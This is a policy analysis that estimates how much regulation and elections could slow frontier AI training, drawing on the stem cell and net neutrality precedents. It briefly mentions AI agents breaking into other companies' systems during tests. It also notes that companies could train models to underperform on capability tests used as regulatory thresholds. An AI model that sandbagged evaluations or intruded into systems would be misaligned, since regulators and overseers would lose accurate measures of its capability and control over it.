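The gun study suggests that a crisis does not always lead to stricter rules. If a Chinese AI system attacked American infrastructure, some Republicans might demand faster American development and fewer state laws. The same attack by an American company's model would strengthen the case for licensing.

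A severe crisis probably narrows the difference between the parties. Suppose that for ordinary incidents p is 5% when Democrats hold the White House and both chambers, and 2% otherwise. Over two years, the chance of a rule is then 33% with Democrats in control and 15% without, a gap of 18 points. Now suppose a disaster also occurs and has a 50% chance of producing a rule under either party. The chances become 66% and 57%, so the gap falls to 9 points.

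## Stem cell funding and net neutrality as test cases

A rule may have little effect on the technology it covers even if officials adopt and keep it. Two American policies offer some evidence: limits on federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research, and net neutrality, which required internet providers to treat all traffic alike. Both changed direction with the presidency, and researchers measured what happened next. American stem cell research fell well behind for about three years and then largely recovered. Economists still disagree about whether net neutrality rules reduced broadband investment at all.

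### Stem cell policy from 2000 to 2013

James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin was the first to isolate human embryonic stem cells, in 1998. These cells can turn into any type of cell in the body, but extracting them meant destroying an embryo. Since 1995 the Dickey-Wicker amendment had barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys embryos, so Thomson used money from Geron, a biotechnology company.

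The Clinton administration read the amendment narrowly. In August 2000 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, offered to fund research on cells that others had already extracted. President George W. Bush put the grant applications on hold after he took office. On August 9, 2001, he announced that federal money could support research on cell lines (self-renewing stocks of cells) that already existed, but not on any created later.

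Bush's policy was the first time the federal government had clearly agreed to fund embryonic stem cell research. It was a restriction only compared with what scientists had expected under Clinton's guidelines, and it did not limit private or state funding.

In 2006, Congress passed a bill to fund research on newer lines, and it passed another in 2007 after Democrats had won both chambers. Bush vetoed both, and Congress did not override either veto. President Obama lifted the limits by executive order on March 9, 2009, and the NIH approved the first new lines that December.

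Two scientists who worked on adult stem cells then sued, arguing that the new grants broke the Dickey-Wicker amendment. In August 2010 a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction in *Sherley v. Sebelius*, and the NIH had to stop its funding until an appeals court suspended the order about two and a half weeks later. The appeals court overturned the injunction in 2011 because it found the amendment ambiguous and the NIH's reading reasonable. The case ended in January 2013, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it. Since *Loper Bright*, a court would have to choose the best reading itself, so the same lawsuit might end differently today.

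President Trump left Obama's order on stem cell funding in place throughout his first term. By then scientists could make cells similar to embryonic stem cells from ordinary adult tissue, so the funding policy mattered less.

### How far American research fell

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, tried to estimate how much research American scientists would have produced without Bush's policy. They chose 16 early papers on human embryonic stem cells from a list the NIH had compiled before his decision. For each year up to 2007, they counted the papers that cited these 16, separating American authors from foreign ones.

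They did the same for early papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. That field also took off in 1998, and no policy restricted it. If the American share had fallen equally in both fields, the cause would probably have been the general spread of science to other countries. A larger fall in stem cells would suggest that the policy was the cause.

American stem cell output was about 51% below the expected level in 2001, 59% below it in 2002 and 2003, and 29% below it from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The average shortfall from 2001 to 2007 was 35% to 40%.

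Richer institutions coped better. Output fell by about 33% at the top 25 American universities and by about 46% elsewhere, and the top universities recovered almost completely after 2003. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised roughly $50 million from donors by 2006. Scientists who used private money for newer lines had to keep that work physically separate from anything the government paid for. In The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, Fred Gage of the Salk Institute said he was limiting his effort in the field because of the time and resources it took. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign co-authors dipped only in 2001.

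The true effect may have been smaller. Bush announced his policy in August 2001, and Furman and colleagues assume that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication, so the policy can explain little of that year's fall. They attribute it to uncertainty after the 2000 election, but halving expected output within months seems a large effect for doubts about grants that nobody had yet received. When they used research on animal and adult stem cells as the comparison, only the fall in 2002 and 2003 stood out. They trust that comparison less because scientists could easily move between the two kinds of stem cell work.

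The foreign laboratories in the comparison may also have expanded because the United States was holding back. *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) cites interviews in which scientists in China, India and Brazil described American reluctance as an opportunity. Any such expansion makes the American shortfall look larger than it was.

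Vakili and colleagues found no significant effect on total American output. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010. American scientists contributed to 34% of them, which matched their share of papers on RNA interference and exceeded their 29% share of other stem cell papers.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Scientists published only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells in the field's first five years, so a total for 1999 to 2010 mostly reflects the years after the recovery had begun and barely shows an early loss.

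State governments also replaced some of the money. In November 2004, on the day Bush won his second term, California voters approved $3 billion in bonds for stem cell research. Lawsuits delayed the bond sales until 2007, and in December 2005 New Jersey became the first state to award research grants. American output was already recovering by then, so donors and foreign partners probably started the recovery and the states sustained it. State funding totaled $250 million in 2007, nearly three times what the NIH spent on this research in 2008. After 2007, output rose in the five states that had begun funding early and fell in the states that never funded the research.

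### What the 2010 injunction did to scientists' plans

Because the *Sherley* injunction halted funding only briefly, it gives some idea of the effect of uncertainty alone. In November 2010, about two months after the money resumed, Aaron Levine of Georgia Tech surveyed 370 American stem cell scientists for *Policy uncertainty and the conduct of stem cell research* (2011). According to California Healthline's *Survey*, 50 (14%) said they were delaying plans for embryonic stem cell research, 34 (9%) said they were moving away from it, and 44 (12%) said uncertainty was impeding their work.

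The lawsuit was still open, so these scientists had good reason to expect another halt. Levine found effects even among those who worked on other kinds of cells. The judge had said his order would have little impact on embryonic stem cell scientists, but according to Georgia Tech's summary of the survey, the results conflict with that view.

The survey relied on scientists' own accounts of their plans, and those who opposed the lawsuit had a motive to describe it as harmful. Even taken at face value, the answers suggest that most of the scientists continued their work.

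### The net neutrality reversals

Net neutrality rules stop internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites, or charging websites for faster delivery. The Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) power to impose them depends on how broadband is classified under the Communications Act. The commission can regulate broadband heavily if it is a "telecommunications service," like a telephone line, but mostly cannot if it is an "information service."

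| FCC decision | President | What it did | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2010 | Obama | Imposed rules without reclassifying broadband | A court struck down the main rules in January 2014 |
| February 2015 | Obama | Classified broadband as telecommunications and imposed stricter rules | A court upheld it in 2016 |
| December 2017 | Trump | Reversed the classification and repealed the rules | A court upheld most of it in 2019 |
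| April 2024 | Biden | Largely restored the 2015 policy | A court suspended it in August 2024 and struck it down in January 2025 |

One federal appeals court upheld both the FCC's 2015 classification of broadband and the opposite classification in its 2017 order, deferring to the commission each time. In *In re MCP No. 185* (2025), the Sixth Circuit applied *Loper Bright* and held that broadband providers offer only an information service, writing that "we can end the FCC's vacillations." Unless another court disagrees, a future Democratic commission would need a new statute to bring the rules back.

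Despite 15 years of argument, strict federal net neutrality rules were in force only from June 2015 to June 2018. The 2024 version never took effect.

State laws replaced some of the repealed protections. The 2017 order barred states from writing their own net neutrality rules, but the court that upheld the repeal struck down that blanket ban. Washington and California passed laws in 2018, and California began enforcing its law in 2021. The state laws remain in effect after the Sixth Circuit's ruling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality*. It is awkward for providers to run one national network under two sets of rules, so the repeal probably changed their behaviour less than its text implied.

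### Why the investment studies disagree

When the FCC repealed the net neutrality rules in 2017, it argued that heavy regulation discouraged providers from building networks. In theory, letting providers sell fast lanes to websites could raise or lower investment. A provider that can sell them earns more from its network, which encourages investment. But websites pay less for a fast lane if the ordinary lanes are already quick, which discourages providers from improving them.

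The raw spending figures are fairly flat. USTelecom, a trade association of providers, put the industry's capital spending at $78 billion in 2014, $74.8 billion in 2016 and $76.3 billion in 2017. Spending fell by about 4% and then partly recovered before the commission voted for repeal, although providers could see the repeal coming once Trump had won.

Advocates on each side found spending trends in these years that fit their position. Derek Turner of Free Press, which supports the rules, reported in *It's Working* (Turner, 2017) that publicly traded internet providers had raised their spending by more than 5% in the two years after the 2015 vote. The economist Hal Singer found a decline, but AT&T accounted for 93% of it, and the decline depended on leaving out some of AT&T's spending.

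George Ford of the Phoenix Center, a think tank critical of the rules, produced the largest American estimate. According to a summary of his paper in the Benton Institute's *Net Neutrality, Reclassification and Investment*, telecommunications investment from 2011 to 2015 was 20% to 30% lower than expected from other industries' spending, a gap of $30 billion to $40 billion a year. His period starts in 2010, when the commission first raised the idea of reclassifying broadband, but the commission did not reclassify it until 2015. For most of those years, the threat of reclassification alone would have had to cause the whole shortfall. In 2024 the commission gave his study no weight in a draft of its new order, and he replied in *In Response to the FCC* (Ford, 2024).

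*Testing the economics of the net neutrality debate* (Hooton, 2019) found no effect from either the 2010 or the 2015 rules. Christopher Hooton argued that a company's spending in a given year mostly reflects decisions made years earlier, so he used quarterly reports to measure the capital spending that companies had incurred but not yet paid for. He compared telecommunications firms with firms in all other industries.

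But bills awaiting payment may reflect when a company pays its suppliers more than how much it builds. USTelecom's Patrick Brogan argued in *Counterpoint* (Brogan, 2019) that this error invalidated the study. Hooton also had only 270 observations of telecommunications firms, so he could easily have missed a modest effect. The Phoenix Center (2019) pointed out that he was chief economist of the Internet Association, which supported the rules.

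The best evidence of harm comes from outside this American dispute. Briglauer, Cambini and colleagues (2022), in *Net neutrality and high-speed broadband networks*, followed 32 developed countries from 2000 to 2021 and measured new fibre connections, which reflect building more closely than total spending does. They estimate that net neutrality rules cut new fibre investment by 22% to 25%, with a delay of about a year.

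That result is less firm than it sounds. The estimates in Briglauer and colleagues' main table are statistically significant at the 10% level but not at the 5% level. Their alternative method implies cuts of 43% to 58%, which is hard to believe. They also say the size of the effect partly reflects how little fibre anyone was laying at the start of the period. Many of the countries are European Union members that adopted the same rules at the same time, so there are far fewer than 32 independent cases.

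Briglauer and Yoo (2025) review the literature and conclude that net neutrality rules are probably inefficient. An effect of between zero and 5% on total US investment seems the most reasonable estimate. Free Press (2024) argued that other factors affect providers' spending more than regulation does, and the flat investment totals fit that view.

### Where AI differs

| | Stem cells | Net neutrality | A federal AI training rule |
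|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule limits | Federal grants for work on newer cell lines | How providers handle and price traffic | Training itself |
| Who pays for the work | Government, donors and companies | Companies | Companies |
| Who has to comply | Scientists with federal grants | All broadband providers | A handful of developers |
| Can the work move abroad? | Yes | No | Partly |

Neither the stem cell funding limits nor the net neutrality rules banned the expensive work itself. Scientists could still study new stem cell lines with private donations, and providers could still lay fibre. Frontier AI developers pay for their own training, so a limit on federal grants would hardly affect them. A binding limit on training would be much harder to escape, because finding another funder would not make the training legal.

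A closer parallel comes from ten countries, including Germany, Italy and Japan, that Vakili and colleagues identified as constraining the research itself, often by making it illegal. Those countries produced 11% of the papers on human embryonic stem cells, compared with 25% of the papers on RNA interference and 28% of those on other stem cells. Their share was therefore 56% to 61% lower than their shares in the other two fields, and they did not catch up as the United States did. Some of this gap probably reflects public unease that would have discouraged scientists even without a law.

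The burden would also fall on different institutions. Bush's limits did the most damage to universities with the least private money, while AI bills such as the FRONTIER Act place their strictest duties on the richest companies. Those companies have the most money for lawyers and foreign data centres, but regulators find it easier to watch five firms than hundreds of laboratories.

Britain, Israel, Singapore and South Korea all expanded stem cell research, and American scientists co-authored papers with researchers there. If a forecast counts a milestone no matter which country reaches it, an American rule cannot delay it much longer than a foreign developer takes to reach it. Broadband has no equivalent, because networks in other countries cannot serve customers in the United States.

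American stem cell researchers took about six years to catch up, and the worst of the shortfall lasted three. Their recovery is less reassuring for AI than it looks, because a disruption of similar length could last for all three years before the median date in the invented forecast.

States resisted federal policy in both cases, with California in the lead. California funded stem cell research after the federal government restricted its own funding, and it passed a net neutrality law after the FCC repealed the federal rules. State laws could similarly replace a repealed federal AI rule, unless Congress had preempted them. State funding could not get around a federal limit on AI training, however, because developers would still have to comply with it.

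### The size of effect each case supports

Adding up the estimates from Furman and colleagues gives the total loss of American stem cell research from 2001 to 2007, measured in years of expected output:

0.51 + 2 × 0.59 + 4 × 0.29 = 2.85 years

If American scientists would otherwise have done about a third of the world's work, the field lost a little under one year of output over those seven years. That is an upper limit, because it assumes that no foreign laboratory did more as a result. The lower limit, based on Vakili's totals, is roughly zero. Paper counts are a rough measure of progress, since one discovery can matter more than a hundred routine papers.

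If net neutrality rules cut investment by 5% over the three years they were in force, the loss would equal about two months of investment. With the 25% estimate for new fibre, the loss would be nine months.

| Case | Drag on the country's own work | Resulting delay |
|---|---|---|
| Net neutrality, total US investment | 0–5% | Up to 2 months over 3 years |
| Net neutrality, new fibre | Up to 25% | Up to 9 months over 3 years |
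| Bush's stem cell limits | 50–60% for 3 years, then about 30% | Up to 1 year for the world over 7 years |
| Countries that constrained stem cell research itself | Roughly 60%, with no recovery by 2010 | Depends on work elsewhere |

The first row is a reasonable guide to how much an AI disclosure rule would slow AI progress, because neither kind of rule limits what a company builds. The last row is a better starting point for a training rule, although it compares countries with different attitudes to embryo research and does not show how strictly an American president would enforce such a rule.

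## How much a stringent rule would slow frontier training

A federal rule that only required audits would probably slow frontier AI by a percent or two. An enforced cap on the computing power developers use for research could slow it by a third or more. The slowdown depends on which step the rule delays and whether the developer can do other work in the meantime.

Larsen and Dean (2026) argue in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that a rule slows AI development only if it reduces an input, such as computing power or labour, or makes developers use their inputs less efficiently.

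### Audits, paperwork and liability

Audits and reports take staff time, but they rarely delay a training run. Auditors can test a finished model and read its documentation while the developer trains the next one. If paperwork took 2% of researchers' hours, it could hardly slow their work by more than 2%, and compliance staff would do most of it anyway. Developers already do some of this work. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures on how the company divides its computing power and described a plan to embed outside evaluators.

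Badly timed paperwork could cause a longer delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants companies to assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally. If a law made them finish the assessment before starting, a slow assessment would delay the run, although a company could prepare it during the previous run and lose little time.

Disclosure can also make a later training rule easier to impose. Larsen and Dean argue that once auditors can verify how a company uses its chips, legislators can write a limit faster and enforce it better.

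Liability mainly affects the decision to release a model. It may also make companies more careful about internal use, since AI agents have broken into other companies' systems during tests. Amodei wants ordinary tort liability, the duty to pay for harm caused by carelessness, to continue alongside regulation. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but neither estimates how much liability slows companies.

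A rough calculation suggests that a stringent liability rule would not slow frontier training much. If a company faced a 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion judgment (both numbers are invented), its expected cost would be $100 million a year. That would justify a lot of extra testing, but a company that spends many billions on computing power would not cut its research programme over it. The effect would be larger if a judgment could bankrupt the company. Because companies can already be sued, a federal law would add only the difference between the new liability and the old.

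### A 30-day review before release

Suppose a developer finishes a better model every 60 days and starts using each one internally at once. If the government requires a 30-day review before public release, customers get every model 30 days late. The developer's own engineers have each model from the first day and start on its successor on schedule, so internal progress doesn't slow. The public delay doesn't accumulate either, so after six models customers are still 30 days behind, not 180.

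Developers already have more capable models than the ones they sell. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a report by a Chinese technology outlet, describes three Anthropic models from August, September and November that the company had not released. The November model was well ahead of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has since paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety work can keep up. A forecaster who tracked only public releases would mistake this pause for a halt in progress.

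A 30-day review would slow internal progress if it also covered internal use. Engineers would then have to work with the previous model for another month, and AI models now do enough of the research for that to matter.

The review could also create a queue. The research organisation Forethought thinks that if AI automates AI research, the resulting feedback will probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of progress into less than one. The developer that used to produce a better model every 60 days would then produce one every 20. If officials could review only one model at a time, each would wait 10 days longer than the one before, and the 18th, at the end of the first year, would wait 200 days. The developer could skip some models to shorten the queue, and the government could hire more reviewers. But a wait of several months would start to reduce the revenue that pays for the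 developer's computing power, and the release rule would then slow training too.

Faster progress also makes each day of a fixed delay matter more. If progress is three times as fast as before, a 30-day delay puts the public behind by what used to be 90 days of improvement.

### Limits on computing power

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what happens if developers' computing power grows more slowly. They measure capability by time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes half the time. In their model it depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also use compute. If both kinds of compute grow steadily, the growth rates are proportional:

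growth in time horizon = c × growth in compute

Here c is a constant estimated from past data. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the time horizon, a 50% drag for as long as the limit lasts.

They checked one assumption behind this on two families of open models, each trained with the same methods at several sizes. Task length rose almost linearly with training compute on logarithmic scales, though it levelled off somewhat at the highest compute levels. They do not consider this evidence decisive.

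A one-time cut in compute would delay progress, which would then return to its old rate. Larsen and Dean propose capping research on new capabilities at 15% of a company's compute. In their example, the company starts at 64%, so the cap cuts its research compute by a factor of 4.3. In Whitfill and colleagues' data, compute and time horizon both doubled about every seven months, so a cut of that size, about 2.1 doublings, would delay progress by about 15 months. Larsen and Dean's rough estimate, from a different model, is a delay of about a year.

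Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute is the bottleneck and that extra research labour, human or AI, cannot replace it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines the opposite case, in which better software alone sustains the feedback loop and limits on hardware cannot prevent it. In that case, a cap on research compute would still slow experiments, but a cap on buying more chips might have little effect.

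Compute growth may slow down without any rule. Epoch AI, a research group, expects each further tenfold increase in a company's stock of compute to add about a year to the time needed to build it. Using OpenAI's spending projections, Whitfill and colleagues forecast that agents would reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. Progress has sped up since they wrote in November 2025, so those dates are probably too late. Still, a federal limit on compute growth can slow it further only where the limit is tighter than those developers already face.

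Delaying a single training run matters much less than capping research. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic has delayed its next model by six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial." Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that delaying a pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Researchers can spend the six weeks on improvements that make the postponed run better.

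### Limits on AI doing AI research

Amodei proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Work on the next model could continue during the wait, but only with older tools. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automating nearly all white-collar work |
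|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These are Lifland's median estimates, and he stresses that they are highly uncertain. They assume that developers apply the wait to every improvement. The estimates for the longer period also assume that the wait starts in January 2027. The second milestone is delayed more because a lag in the tools compounds as AI takes over more of the research.

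The statistician Olle Häggström has ridiculed Anthropic's 14-day wait. His *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from its dangerous end. Six waits of 14 days would total at most 84 days, and Lifland's figure of four weeks is lower because research continues during the waits.

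*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, includes a stricter option that would allow only models trained at least nine months earlier to assist with AI research. In the LessWrong post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) argue that compute caps slow progress immediately, while deployment lags like this one have a larger effect later. If AI does not speed up its own development, a lag rule should have very little effect.

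### Thresholds that miss efficient models

Any of these rules must define which models it covers, usually by a compute threshold such as the July FRONTIER Act's 10^26 operations. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reported that most Claude models released that year had used less compute than that, including some that set new records. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) summarises his figures.

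Anthropic says it trained most of this year's Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOPs, but its largest models could have used more, as Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. Anthropic might therefore still count as a frontier developer under the July bill, while many of its capable models fell outside the emergency power. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 instead since June.

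Better algorithms would soon make that number outdated too. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about 3.5 times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 3 × 10^25 in a year and 8 × 10^24 in two, so lowering the threshold tenfold would offset about 22 months of progress. Because officials could not lower the July bill's threshold, the bill's coverage would shrink each year unless developers kept making their training runs larger.

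Regulators could measure capability instead. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that companies adopt shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later training refines it. Kaplan (2026) objects in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. A limit on loss alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. A limit on test scores is harder to avoid that way, but a company could train its models to underperform on the tests.

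### Training abroad and Chinese developers

An American company could try to move restricted work to a data centre overseas. Courts presume that federal statutes apply only within the United States, so Congress would have to say clearly that a rule covers American companies' training abroad. Even then, companies could cheat in less visible ways. The AI Futures Project worries about developers generating training data before a cap begins, or paying outside firms to generate it.

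Chinese developers are the larger problem for a forecast because American rules don't bind them. The AI Futures Project estimates that they are four to eight months behind American developers. It thinks they would need about a year to catch up if American work stopped, because much of their progress comes from copying American models and algorithms.

As with stem cells, the rule can delay a milestone that any country's developers can reach only until foreign developers catch up, so Chinese developers' lag limits the delay. If the rule slows American developers by 25%, they lose three months of progress each year. Chinese developers who are six months behind and keep their current speed would draw level after two years, and the rule could not delay the milestone any further. If losing American models to copy slows them enough to double the gap, they would draw level after four years. If American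 development stopped completely, they would draw level within about a year.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) considers the American position safer than that. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, which would let it speed up again if it had to. Parrack acknowledges that the advantage could shrink if export controls failed, or if China pooled its chips and the United States could not. The advantage would also matter less if strong models need fewer chips to train, as Kaplan's figures suggest.

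### Estimates of drag

The drag from these delays depends on how far away the milestone was. If a rule delays a milestone by D months when it would otherwise have been T months away, the average drag is D / (T + D). Forecasts of T vary widely. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) forecasts AI that can outperform top experts in February 2029, while the AI Futures Project forecasts it in July 2027. Those dates are 25 months and 6 months after January 2027.

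A 60-to-90-day wait that delays development by about four months then implies a drag of 14% on the slow forecast and 40% on the fast one. A 15% compute cap that delays it by a year implies 32% and 67%. By interpolation, a 30-day hold on internal use would cause a delay of about two months, or a drag of 7% to 25%. Even the low figures may be too high for waits and holds, because AI does less of the research in a slower forecast. The ranges below are judgments based on these figures and on the stem cell and net neutrality cases. They assume that the government enforces the rule against all leading American developers.

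| Kind of rule | Plausible drag on internal progress | Central guess | Effect on the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rule | 0–3% | 1% | Negligible |
| Release rule, internal use exempt | 0–5% | 2% | Each model 1–3 months late |
| Release rule that also covers internal use | 5–25% | 12% | Each model 1–3 months late, with slower progress |
| Training rule | 15–60% | 35% | Much the same as internally |

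A full pause would slow frontier training by more than the top of the range while it lasted. An emergency order against one company would usually do much less, even if it stopped that company for 135 days, because it would delay the frontier only until the company's closest rival caught up.

### The argument that elections barely matter

Given the record so far, many forecasters could reasonably ignore elections. Federal AI policy changed direction twice between 2023 and 2026, and neither change limited an American training run. If future changes resemble those two, who wins the next election should hardly affect when AI reaches a given milestone.

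The argument is especially strong when the winner wants to deregulate, because drag cannot fall below zero. Repealing a disclosure rule with a drag of 1% would speed progress by about 1%, and repealing a voluntary accord might change nothing. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* explains that even lifting a real limit on compute leads to a burst of progress only if the limit ends suddenly and developers can return to where they would have been. Elections also have little effect on some of the things that slow developers now, such as the time it takes to build data centres.

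The weak point is the assumption that future swings will resemble past ones, because two swings are very little evidence. Neither limited training, but the correction used for the Mexico City policy gives a 25% chance that the next one will.

The proposals have also changed. The SAFE AI Act contains a training rule and has a Republican sponsor. Amodei now wants the government to be able to block internal training that poses an unacceptable risk. According to the AI Futures Project, more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace development. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects the government to attempt this in some form before long. Little of this existed at the time of the 2024 presidential election.

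A defender of the argument can reply that bills weaken on the way through Congress and take effect late. Amodei (2026) complains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act. SAFE would also start late and leave its limits on pace to the agency's discretion.

Supporters may also want less of a slowdown than the word "pacing" suggests. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who signed the letter, says in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that he has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. Even that could mean a lot of drag. If AI progress would otherwise speed up to three times today's rate and a rule held it to twice, the drag would be a third.

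The stronger part of the reply is that a rule would start late, and how much this matters depends on when the milestone arrives. In the hypothetical forecast, a new president's rule would probably come too late to affect about 55% of the probability. The other 45% includes the whole late tail, where a 35% drag lasting several years could delay the milestone by a year or more, unless a Chinese developer reached it first.

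## Policy uncertainty and investment in AI infrastructure

An election can affect investment in AI before officials adopt any new rule. A data centre takes years to build and pay off, so a company that can't tell which rules will apply has a reason to delay building one. In most industries, companies invest a little less when policy is uncertain. The largest buyers of AI computing power have kept raising their spending anyway. State limits on data centres, some already in force, are probably a bigger threat to the supply of computing power than uncertainty about federal policy.

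### The value of waiting

Suppose a company can spend $10 billion on a data centre now or wait a year until after an election. There is a 60% chance that the winner leaves data centres alone, which would make this one worth $15 billion. There is a 40% chance that the winner restricts them, which would make it worth $6 billion. (These numbers are invented.) The average profit from building now, in billions of dollars, is

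0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 6 − 10 = 1.4

A company that waits can drop the project if the election goes badly. If it discounts profits by 10% for the year's delay, the average profit from waiting is

0.6 × (15 − 10) / 1.1 = 2.7

The company should wait, although building now would be profitable on average. Uncertainty alone causes the delay. If the company knew that the centre would be worth $11.4 billion, the average of the two outcomes, it would build at once, because waiting would only postpone the same profit. Economists call the benefit of keeping the choice open the "option value of waiting". Even if the friendly candidate wins and never signs a rule, the centre opens a year late.

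This result assumes that the company cannot undo its investment. If it could recover the whole $10 billion after a bad election, building now would be worth $3.0 billion, slightly more than waiting. Real data centres fall between these two cases, because a company can move its chips to another state but not its buildings. Google said servers and networking equipment made up about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

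Exemptions for projects already under way, which officials often grant, can reverse the result. If a data centre started before the election kept its full $15 billion value whoever won, building now would be worth $5 billion, and companies would hurry to start.

### Why a race changes the answer

Suppose two companies face this choice. If one builds while the other waits, and the election goes well, the early builder wins the best customers, so its centre is worth $18 billion and the latecomer's only $11 billion. If they move at the same time, each centre is worth $15 billion, as before. The table shows one company's average profit in billions of dollars.

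| | Rival builds now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Company builds now | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Company waits | 0.5 | 2.7 |

Each company does better by building now, whatever its rival does, so both build and earn 1.4 each. They would have earned 2.7 each if both had waited.

Executives sometimes describe their position this way. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that spreading the spending over 25 years "might be more convenient, but that's not the world that we live in."

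A lender that finances a data centre earns the same interest whichever AI company wins. Unlike an AI company, it gains nothing from moving first, so it has reason to wait when policy is uncertain. Political uncertainty could therefore do more harm to companies that borrow to build than to companies that use their own profits.

### Evidence from other industries

Scott Baker, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis introduced the best-known index of policy uncertainty in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (2016). The index counts articles in ten large American newspapers that mention the economy, uncertainty and a policy term such as "Congress" or "regulation". A rise as large as the one between 2005–06 and 2011–12 tended to come before a fall of about 6% in investment. This does not show that uncertainty caused the fall, because newspapers write more about uncertainty when the economy is already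 in trouble.

In *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment* (2016), Huseyin Gulen and Mihai Ion compared the index with quarterly investment by American companies. When the index doubled, investment rates were about 8.7% lower. To separate policy from general economic trouble, they removed the part of the American index that moved with Canada's, since the two economies share many shocks. The effect remained and was larger for companies whose investments were hard to reverse, as expected from the waiting example.

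Elections offer a cleaner test of how policy uncertainty affects investment because many countries fix election dates by law, so a weak economy cannot have caused them. Brandon Julio and Youngsuk Yook studied companies in 48 countries from 1980 to 2005 and found that they invested 4.8% less in election years. Candace Jens (2017) studied US elections for governor and found that investment fell about 5% before them, and up to 15% among the companies most exposed to politics. Her study is the closest match for data centres, which depend heavily on state permits.

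Past reversals can also make companies distrust new policies. Kira Fabrizio (2013) studied state laws that required utilities to buy renewable energy. The laws prompted less new investment in states that had previously passed and then repealed laws restructuring their electricity markets.

The evidence on how elections affect innovation is mixed. Utpal Bhattacharya and colleagues (2017) found that patenting fell around national elections in 43 countries, and that the type of policy in place made little difference on average. But Julian Atanassov, Brandon Julio and Tiecheng Leng found that American companies spent about 4.6% more on research and development in years when their state elected a governor. The increase was larger where companies faced more competition, which fits the race example.

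Most of these effects are too small to matter much for AI timelines. A company that cuts its annual investment by 5% loses about 18 days of spending, and often makes up some of it after the election.

### What the cloud companies are spending

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft buy a large share of the world's AI chips, partly for their own models and partly to rent to developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The table gives their combined capital spending. The 2024 figure is derived from a comparison in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which also collects the companies' guidance for 2026. The 2025 figure is the sum of the spending in their quarterly reports.

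| Year | Combined capital spending |
|---|---|
| 2024 | About $250 billion |
| 2025 | About $410 billion |
| 2026 | $720–740 billion (guidance in October) |
| 2027 | No total yet, but about $1 trillion seems likely to Fitzgerald |

The companies have not given figures for 2027 so far, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald adds that an effort to pace AI development could keep the total below $1 trillion. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that the research firm TrendForce expects a wider group of nine companies, four of them Chinese, to spend $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027.

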